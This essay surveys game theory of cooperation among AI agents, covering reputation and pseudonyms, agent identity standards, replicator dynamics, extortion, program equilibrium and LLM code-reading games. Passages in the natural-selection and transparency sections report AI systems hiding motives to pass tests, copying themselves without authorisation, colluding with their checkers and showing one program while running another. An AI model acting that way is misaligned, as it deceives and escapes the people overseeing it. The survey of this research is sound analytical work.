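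Even an honest review can hurt the reviewer if the other side can rate them in return. Buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay used to rate each other, and Wolitzky describes evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers retaliated against bad ratings with bad ratings of their own. In 2008 eBay switched to letting only buyers give ratings.

A defector can also buy off the punishers. For example, suppose A owes B a debt and would gain 2.5 by not paying. The relationship between A and B is worth 1 to each of them, the one between A and C is worth 3, and the one between B and C is worth 1. If C would drop A for cheating B, A stands to lose 4, so it pays the debt. But C would lose only its relationship with B by staying with A, so A can offer C 1 to stay. Defaulting then loses A its relationship with B and the payment to C, a total of 2, which leaves A 0.5 ahead. In this model, which Wolitzky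 reviews, the most that A can credibly promise B is the combined value of the chains of relationships connecting them, with each chain worth only as much as its weakest link. Survey data on loans in two Peruvian shantytowns fit that prediction.

### Cheap pseudonyms

All of these records depend on agents keeping their names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when agents can take new names for free. Their model uses the running payoffs with 1 subtracted from each. Each round, agents change partners, and a fraction α of them leave and are replaced by newcomers. Everyone can see every name's history.

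A simple rule sustains nearly full cooperation among agents with permanent names: defect only against an agent that broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails if agents can change names freely, because an agent can defect, take a new name and receive the trust given to newcomers.

The remedy is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, a newcomer always cooperates, but an established partner sometimes defects on it. An agent that defects and returns under a new identity then loses at least as much as it gained by defecting. If agents stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), established agents must defect on newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff is close to 1 − α/(2 − α) of the gain from full cooperation, or about 95%. If agents stay for only four rounds on average, it is about 86%.

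Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional errors, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers must accept worse terms at first. In principle, agents could trust newcomers after any round without a defection, but in a large population almost every round contains one. Even honest newcomers are therefore treated as possible past cheats under new names. New sellers on eBay, for example, accept lower prices, and newcomers to online card trading had to send their cards first.

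### Agents that can be copied, renamed or retrained

People who changed names online in 2001 still had to keep up the new identity themselves every day. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that software can create and run new identities automatically. This also makes Sybil attacks easier, because false endorsers take little effort to create.

Retraining causes the opposite problem, in which the agent changes but keeps its name. An owner could earn a good record with a careful, expensive model and then substitute a cheap or malicious one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this kind of model swapping among the threats to agent identity. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with replaced code. Even an innocent update makes old evidence less reliable,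 because that evidence describes how the previous model behaved.

A good reputation can make cheating more attractive. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business, so it has more future income to lose but also more money to steal. If agents can steal 60% of what they handle, a newcomer handling 100 can take 60, and an established agent handling 10,000 can take 6,000. Whether the record deters theft depends on how long the agent would take to rebuild it under a new name.

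### Identifiers and the people behind them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems outside the agents that would make agents easier to hold to account. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. Certification attaches claims about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent and can include both the binding and the certificates.

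Binding addresses disposable names most directly, because a principal cannot replace itself as easily as it can replace its agent's name. It also helps against Sybil attacks. Gradient Institute suggests that others can disregard a hundred endorsements if they all lead back to the same principal. But binding works by giving the principal a reason to correct the agent. An agent that has picked up an aim in training may not care whether its principal pays a fine, so the penalty restrains the agent only if the principal can find the problem and fix it.

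The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked logs could help attackers choose targets. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's identity and reveal it only when needed. Friedman and Resnick had proposed a more private identifier that each person can obtain only once for each market or forum. With suitable encryption, the issuer can check that a person has not already received one, then sign a new identifier without learning which one it is. This removes the need for dues, but somebody still has to verify that each applicant is a distinct person.

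Certificates, by contrast, can fail because the certifier doesn't check anything. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without the checks it claimed to make. Sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. It is also unclear when an agent's certificate should lapse after its model changes.

Tracing an agent after it has done harm is difficult even when its developer keeps good records. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Neither company had all the information at first. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a protocol that would let a victim ask the developer which session an interaction came from, so that agents would not have to disclose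 their operators all the time.

Standards for AI agent identity are at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST consulted on a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the subject kept coming up at a meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, and that much of the discussion concerned old, unsolved problems of delegation and privacy. One draft specification, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, ties an agent's name to a web domain and a cryptographic key. A partner can then check who controls the name, but an owner can still abandon one domain and register another.

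### Fees and deposits

A market can also charge for new names. An entry fee replaces the dues and lets members trust newcomers at once, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's model with α = 0.1, a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10 and a single defection gains 1, so a fee slightly above 1 deters most agents from defecting and returning under a new name. If some owners are so rich that money matters to them only a hundredth as much, the fee must exceed 100 to deter them. Everyone else then stays out, because the fee is more than they would gain from cooperating.

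A deposit costs an honest agent less, because the agent gets the money back. But somebody has to decide when an agent has cheated, and the agent cannot use the money while it is held. Gatta and colleagues' model shows how large the deposit may have to be. Suppose an agent earns a 10% fee on the money it handles and could steal 60% of it, and that tying up a deposit costs 5% of the deposit's value. Leaving aside future business and the cost of doing the work, cheating pays more than honesty until the deposit reaches about 53% of the money handled. A deposit that size cuts an honest agent's earnings from 10% to about 7.4% of that money. An agent with valuable future business needs a smaller deposit, though it may be hard to tell which agents those are.

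### An open register in practice

The largest test so far is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for publicly registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's own controllers can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

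| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Reviewers could rate an agent without evidence that they had dealt with it, and the rating could be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single new rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The standard's designers had warned against using raw averages and expected others to build filters. Xiong and colleagues found that no system for judging the reviewers existed yet.

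Newer proposals give weight only to links that cost something to create. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Circle, rates a seller by following chains of past payments outward from buyers and sellers the user already trusts. As with the loans in Peru, a chain's weakest link limits how much trust it can carry, so a thousand fake identities behind one small payment add almost nothing. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers' ratings, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than against a standard method that relies on similarity between buyers. The 66 million payments in the data totaled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each, so they are weak evidence of how the method would hold up against an attacker with a large sum to gain.

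*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payments. However highly fake identities rate one another, they cannot increase the amount that honest agents are willing to risk on the group containing them. Both methods leave an honest newcomer in the position that Friedman and Resnick described. It has no links to trusted agents, so it has to accept small or unfavourable deals until it has earned those links.

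## Selection among strategies: how defection spreads and what stops it

When owners replace their agents with ones that earn more, the mix of strategies in a population changes even though no agent ever reconsiders its own. The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics, in which agents from a very large population meet at random and strategies that earn more than average become more common. If xᵢ is the share of agents using strategy i, fᵢ is what the strategy earns and f̄ is the average for the whole population, the share changes at the rate

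dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Biologists use the equation for animals that leave more offspring, but it applies equally well to firms that copy a more profitable rival's agent.

### Why cooperators disappear from one-round games

Suppose a share x of agents cooperates, the rest defect, and every meeting is a single round. A cooperator earns 2x on average, because it gets 2 from other cooperators and nothing from defectors. A defector earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Defectors are ahead by exactly 1 whatever the mix, and the equation becomes

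dx/dt = −x(1 − x).

This is negative as long as both strategies are present. A population that starts with 99% cooperators has 1% after about 9.2 units of time, where one unit is the time in which a payoff lead of 1 multiplies the ratio of defectors to cooperators by about 2.7. The average payoff, 1 + x, falls from 1.99 to 1.01 over that period, but selection depends only on which agents are earning more at the time. García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, a critical review of such models, that any strategy that always earns less than some other strategy also dies out.

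### The share that tit-for-tat needs

Repetition changes the result. At δ = 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat agents each earn 2 per round, for a total of 10. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 4, while the defector earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 7.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
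|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
| **Agent always defects** | 7 | 5 |

If tit-for-tat's share of the population is p, it earns 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and permanent defectors earn 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p. Tit-for-tat earns more if 4p > 1, so it spreads to the whole population if its share starts above 25% and dies out if it starts below.

At δ = 0.6 the four totals are 5, 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and tit-for-tat needs two thirds of the population. In general it needs a share of (1 − δ)/δ, which is the same expression as the trust an agent needs in its partner before it should start cooperating under grim trigger.

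Because of this threshold, cooperation can collapse without any agent becoming less cooperative. For example, if 60% of agents in a market play tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8, their share grows. If shorter contracts then reduce δ to 0.6, 60% is below the new threshold and the share starts to shrink. Restoring the longer contracts will reverse the decline only if more than 25% of agents still play tit-for-tat.

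### Meeting one's own kind

Random meetings are the worst case for a rare cooperative strategy, because nearly all its partners are defectors. Suppose instead that an agent meets its own kind with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. At δ = 0.8, a few tit-for-tat agents among defectors then earn 10r + 4(1 − r) = 4 + 6r, compared with about 5 for the defectors, so they can spread from almost nothing if r is above 1/6. With r = 0.1, the share of tit-for-tat agents needed for the strategy to spread falls from 25% to about 11%. At δ = 0.6, r must be above about 0.29 for them to spread from almost nothing.

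When r is above 1/2, even agents that cooperate unconditionally can spread in one-round games. A cooperator loses 1 to give its partner 2, and because of the sorting, more than half of those benefits go to other cooperators. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals make sacrifices for close relatives.

Fixed neighbours have a similar effect. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* describes simulations on a grid in which agents played only their neighbours, and each position then adopted the best-scoring strategy nearby. When agents made no mistakes, those that always defected spread briefly before tit-for-tat predominated, and most runs settled within a few tens of steps.

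An operator could sort AI agents by matching each one with partners that have reciprocated before. Sorting by developer would be less reliable, since two customers can give the same model opposite instructions.

### How cooperation decays

Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, nobody defects, so nobody retaliates. An unconditional cooperator then earns 10 per match, the same as everyone else, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. But a permanent defector earns 15 against an unconditional cooperator and only 7 against tit-for-tat. If a share q of the population cooperates unconditionally, the first defector earns 7 + 8q per match on average, while the others earn 10. Defectors can therefore invade once q is above 3/8.

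The invasion may be brief. Unconditional cooperators get nothing from a defector, while tit-for-tat gets 4, so the unconditional cooperators decline faster. If tit-for-tat makes up more than 25% of the population when the unconditional cooperators are nearly gone, it recovers. Otherwise, defection takes over.

Other strategies have a similar weakness. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that when the future matters enough, no strategy without randomness is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, meaning none can keep out every rare alternative or combination of alternatives. Any such strategy has variants that behave identically except in situations the original never produces. Selection cannot remove these variants, and if they spread, they can let in a third strategy that the original would have kept out.

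Mistakes speed up the decay. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that unconditional cooperators avoid tit-for-tat's runs of retaliation. Selection then favours unconditional cooperators, whose share would otherwise drift by chance. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 simulations, defectors took over first, a small group of near-tit-for-tat players displaced them, and a more forgiving strategy then replaced tit-for-tat.

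Nowak and Sigmund reported the next year that win-stay lose-shift often did even better. If it accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting and earns 3 a round, which stops such cooperators from accumulating. With the payoffs used here, though, it remains vulnerable to deliberate defection.

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) modeled a finite population with only three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate. Players occasionally changed strategy at random. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, but it could still spend nearly all its time playing tit-for-tat.

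Tit-for-tat can restart the cycle despite its threshold because the threshold is only about 1% in long matches (δ = 0.99) and chance matters in finite populations. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that one tit-for-tat player among 99 permanent defectors has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a strategy with no advantage. This chance is small, but it recurs because new strategies keep appearing.

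Imhof and colleagues also slightly reduced tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its complexity. AI agents using this strategy would face a similar reduction because they need to store and check records of their partners. If the reduction is 0.1 per match, unconditional cooperators increase relative to tit-for-tat whenever permanent defectors make up less than 2.5% of the population. A developer that removed the record-keeping to save money would notice no harm until the defectors came back. Regular tests with simulated defectors might prevent this, provided that agents receive a lower payoff when they fail to retaliate.

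These models are poor guides to how much cooperation to expect. García and Traulsen object that two of the three strategies in this kind of model are cooperative, so random changes favour cooperation from the start. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly. Their earlier paper, *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), found less cooperation under other reasonable assumptions about which new strategies arise. New AI agents come from copying, retraining and redesign, and nobody knows which strategies these processes will tend to produce.

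### Extortion

A strategy can also exploit a partner while still giving it a reason to cooperate. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player in a long repeated game can fix a relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share y of rounds, the agent cooperates in 0.8y of them. Each act of cooperation costs 1 and gives 2, so over a very long match the averages are

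agent: 1 − 0.8y + 2y = 1 + 1.2y

partner: 1 − y + 1.6y = 1 + 0.6y.

The agent's gain above 1 is always twice its partner's. This is extortion, because the partner can improve its own payoff only by improving the extortioner's by twice as much. A partner that maximizes its own payoff will cooperate in every round and get 1.6, while the extortioner gets 2.2.

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each returns only 80% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation shrinks by a fifth with every reply until both earn 1 per round. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also end up earning 1 each. A few extortioners in a population of tit-for-tat players would therefore earn about 1 while the others earned 2. In a population of extortioners, a lone unconditional cooperator would earn 1.6 while the extortioners earned 1 from each other.

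This helps explain why Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that extortion in sufficiently large populations was only a passing stage that helped them move from selfish strategies to compliant ones, which never get higher payoffs than their partners. How agents change their strategies also matters. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), Szolnoki and Perc found that extortion could not persist on a network where agents copied neighbours with higher payoffs. It could survive alongside four other strategies when agents instead switched to whatever would improve their own immediate payoff. Extortion is probably more dangerous in a lasting relationship with one dependent partner, such as a small supplier whose agent has no other buyer, than in an open market.

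The same kind of control can enforce equal payoffs. Tit-for-tat matches its partner's cooperation in full, so over a long game both earn 1 + y, and the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising both equally. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025), McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues simulated a self-interested learner facing different fixed strategies. The learner quickly learned to cooperate against tit-for-tat. It also learned to cooperate against win-stay lose-shift, but this could be slow and temporarily lower the payoff of the player using that strategy. It learned to defect against most other strategies.

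McAvoy and colleagues also give an algorithm that lets an agent learn an equalising strategy from experience, even if the payoffs change during the game. One agent could then bring about cooperation without a central authority or its partner's agreement. However, the method applies to two agents in interchangeable positions, and it relies on the partner wanting to raise its own payoff. A partner that wants to finish ahead of its rival gains nothing by cooperating if their payoffs always rise together.

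### Hendrycks's argument about competition among developers

Dan Hendrycks applies natural selection to AI development in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents meet all three because developers build many different agents, base new ones on old designs or data, and drop those that sell badly.

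Hendrycks then argues that selfish agents will spread faster. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so its owner may outcompete a more scrupulous rival. Similarly, an AI that has become essential to a firm's daily work is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off, even if neither wants to survive. Software is also replaced so quickly that people have little time to notice and correct the trend.

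Selfishness has a broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it does not know what a human is. Such an AI might still deal honestly with every other agent it meets, so the displacement of workers by AIs is not evidence that selection favours defection.

Selection can also favour cooperation. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes five ways this can happen, each of which requires the benefit of a cooperative act to be large enough relative to its cost. The last column of the table gives the condition for the payoffs used throughout.

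| Route | Why cooperators can spread | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Partners return help later | Chance of another round above 1/2 |
| Indirect reciprocity | A good reputation attracts help | Chance of knowing a partner's reputation above 1/2 |
| Kin selection | Help goes to relatives | Relatedness above 1/2 |
| Network reciprocity | Cooperators form clusters | Fewer than two neighbours on average |
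| Group selection | Cooperative groups outgrow others | More groups than members per group |

Hendrycks discusses all of these except network reciprocity and concludes that they will not protect people. Reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer in return. AIs resemble one another more than they resemble us, so kin selection would favour other AIs. Group selection encourages kindness within a group but hostility towards outsiders.

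Most of this concerns how AIs would treat humans. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could well emerge among AIs, but warns that evolution could leave them in perpetual conflict with one another. The models above allow both outcomes. Selection for high payoffs removes cooperators from one-round games but spreads tit-for-tat in repeated games once enough of the population plays it. Predicting whether competing developers' agents will defect therefore also requires knowing how often the agents meet again and which strategies are already common.

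### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Developers decide which AI systems to build and release, so Boudry and Friederich call today's systems domesticated. Customers want reliable products, so developers have reason to discard a model that deceives customers.

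Competition has made other technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Regulation, engineering and liability law also helped. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and engineers understand it less well. They also warn that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people breed some dogs to fight.

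The airline comparison is weaker for agents that deal with each other. A passenger suffers if the plane crashes, but the owner of a negotiating agent may profit if the agent cheats a supplier. Customers will select for agents that are reliable towards them, but those agents may still defect on everyone else. Reputation and the law can each make the owner bear some of the supplier's loss. In the one-round game, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators. If a regulator catches a quarter of defections, a fine above 4 makes defectors earn less on average, and the same dynamics then remove defectors instead of cooperators.

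But a rule selects for whatever its enforcers can observe. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that breeders worked the same way for millennia without understanding genetics.

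But an advanced AI, unlike a dog, might work out what it is being tested for. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI could hide its motives to pass selection, but object that this assumes the selfishness the argument was supposed to explain. An aim that an agent picked up by accident in training could supply the missing motive. Natural selection could then spread the problem even though it hadn't created it.

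Both sides agree that the danger grows if AIs begin to copy themselves without human control. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where an open environment does the selecting. In their reply to Boudry, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Partial control may not be enough, because the copies that escape deletion produce the next generation. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour traits that help AIs escape.

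Boudry doubts that this is close but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators first need a measurable way to decide when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

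## Commitments that other agents can check

Repetition, reputation and selection all support cooperation through the later consequences of a meeting. They cannot help when two agents meet once and nothing follows from it, and a promise alone does not bind either agent. But a software agent may be able to show its partner the program that will decide its move. The partner can then check, before either acts, that the program follows a rule such as "cooperate if the other program will cooperate".

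Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each agent or its owner submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side could raise its payoff by submitting a different one. An agent that switches to defection can make its partner defect too, which can't happen in the ordinary one-round game, where agents choose their actions directly.

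### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

The simplest design cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program defects and the first owner gets at most 1, so neither owner gains by switching.

Any difference between the programs' text prevents cooperation. If a rival firm writes the same rule with one extra space, both programs defect and each gets 1. Competing developers would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

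### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Because the proof is about the partner's behaviour, the wording of the partner's code does not matter. A partner also cannot exploit the program, because the logical system it uses proves only true statements, so a partner that is proved to cooperate will do so. Andrew Critch later adapted the idea to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

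Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if their length limit is high enough, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

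A small change to the rule can leave a program open to exploitation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Against the original design, it cooperates and gets 0, while the original design defects and gets 3. The proof relies on the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. The original design never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

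The search for proofs is finite but far too slow to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them. The program may also fail to recognize some partners that cooperate. If a partner cooperates only because its own search has failed, a proof of that failure may exceed the length limit. Whether it does depends on an open problem in logic.

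### Programs that simulate each other

A program could instead run its partner's code and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the partner's action. When two such programs interact, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 runs if ε = 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both agents always cooperate.

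Suppose a partner cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and with the running payoffs the partner gets

1 − p + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This rises with p whenever ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.05, a partner that always defects gets 1.1 and one that always cooperates gets 2.

The method is easy to program, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it works even on programs that are hard to interpret. With three players, however, each program has to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, every simulation then starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow without limit. A shared source of random numbers can fix this by making all the simulations at the same depth stop together.

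Running a rival's code also has practical risks. In *The Darwin Game*, an entrant in a programming contest worried that opponents' code might be slow, behave randomly or contain a trap that would disqualify anyone who simulated it. The entrant decided to simulate only programs with at most two opening brackets, because such simple programs could hide few tricks.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a proof-seeking program and a simulating one can cooperate with each other, so developers don't all have to choose the same design. If the proof-seeking program cooperates, the simulating one is certain to cooperate too, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

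### Committing in small steps

Agents can also bind themselves gradually. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describes two agents that take turns adding lines to their programs. The first agent commits to a line that makes it cooperate with probability 40%, and the second adds the same line to its own program. The first then adds another line, which applies if the earlier one did not trigger cooperation, and so on. Each agent's chance of cooperating rises from 40% to 64%, then 78%, and eventually approaches 100%.

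If the second agent refuses to add its first line, it gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it could get by continuing. The first agent risks little, since its payoff against a defector falls only from 1 to 0.6. However, the sequence must have no agreed last line. The agent due to add it would do better to leave it out, and the whole sequence would unravel like a repeated game with a known last round.

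### Cooperating with similar agents

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that agents can cooperate without seeing each other's code. Each agent sees only a number that measures how differently the two make the decision at hand. The agent cooperates if this number is no higher than a threshold its owner chose.

In the main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both agents always cooperate. If one owner lowers its agent's threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2, the gap becomes x and the partner cooperates with probability 1 − x. The changed agent cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because its threshold has fallen and the gap has grown. With the payoffs used so far, it saves 2x by cooperating less but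 loses 2x because its partner cooperates less, so the owner only breaks even. If cooperation gave the partner 3 instead of 2, the owner would lose x.

Similarity can also rule out unfair outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, given a suitable measure of similarity, the best equilibrium gives both agents the same payoff, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

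The agents also need a similarity score they can trust, perhaps from a third party that has inspected both. The score has to measure how similarly the agents make decisions, not just whether they run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most of the language models cooperated more when they were given a higher similarity score.

### Merging goals

Two AIs could go further and build a single successor to replace them. Its goal would be a weighted sum of theirs, and they would hand it everything they control. Neither could then defect, because only the successor would remain. Some forecasts of alliances among highly capable AIs depend on this possibility.

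Suppose AI A wants to build telescopes and AI B wants to plant forests. If they stay separate, each spends much of its resources guarding against the other.

| Plan | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay separate | 4 | 4 |
| Mostly telescopes | 9 | 3 |
| A mixture | 7 | 6 |
| Mostly forests | 2 | 10 |

If the successor gives equal weight to both goals, it scores the mixture at 6.5 and the two lopsided plans at 6 each, so it chooses the mixture. Both AIs then do better than they would separately. With a weight of 0.7 on A's goal, the successor would build mostly telescopes. B would get 3, and would do better to refuse the merger. The successor chooses the mixture only if the weight on A's goal is between about 0.44 and 0.6.

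Agreeing on equal weights would not be enough, because the two AIs' payoffs have no common unit. If A doubled all its numbers, its preferences would stay the same, but an equally weighted successor would build mostly telescopes. Each AI therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. A standard bargaining rule avoids this by multiplying the two AIs' gains over staying separate and choosing the plan with the highest product. But the result then depends on what each AI would get without a deal, so each has a reason to strengthen its position before the talks, for instance by arming itself.

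Handing resources over to the successor also creates a dilemma, because an AI that secretly kept some resources, or a copy of itself, could turn on the successor. Both AIs would also have to verify the successor's goal, which may be impossible if the goal is spread through a neural network and nobody can isolate it.

### Code that agents cannot read or trust

Most of today's advanced agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers instead of a few readable lines of code. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that full transparency would require at least one network to take in another as large as itself. Duclaux and colleagues hope that tools for studying the inside of networks will eventually let agents reason about one another, but their results concern very small programs.

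An agent might also show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can change what they do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomises are those of the ordinary game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing an agent's behaviour has the same limitation if the agent can tell a test from a real deal.

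Somebody therefore has to guarantee that the code shown is the code that runs. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can inspect one another. Smart contracts cover only actions that the program itself controls, such as payments, so they cannot make a firm prepare its data properly. Agents could also use a mediator, a third party that acts for them under a plan they know in advance. Tewolde and colleagues have tested mediators with language models.

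Agents may need only partial transparency to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs imperfect information about which of the eight they were facing. In one version, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its partner was one it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the partner's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it under replicator dynamics. Programs that required complete certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The exact threshold depends on the chosen programs, so we can infer little about real agents from it, but the result suggests that a small change in what agents know about each other could have a large effect.

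Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because letting an AI learn more about the AI that checks its work could make it easier for the two to collude.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Neural networks are unreadable, but a language model can get around this by writing a short program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless text. Newer models would probably do better. But the test did not cover how a strategy responds to defection, which an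 agent must also know to tell a conditional cooperator from a cooperator it can exploit.

In the main experiment, two agents running the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds. Before each new set of ten rounds, they saw each other's code and the results and wrote new programs, for ten sets in all. The programs could also read each other's current code during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, while others were also told to do so cooperatively or to deceive where it helped.

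The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first set, and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. The agents were therefore relying largely on repeated play, so the experiment is weak evidence that readable code can sustain cooperation in a single meeting.

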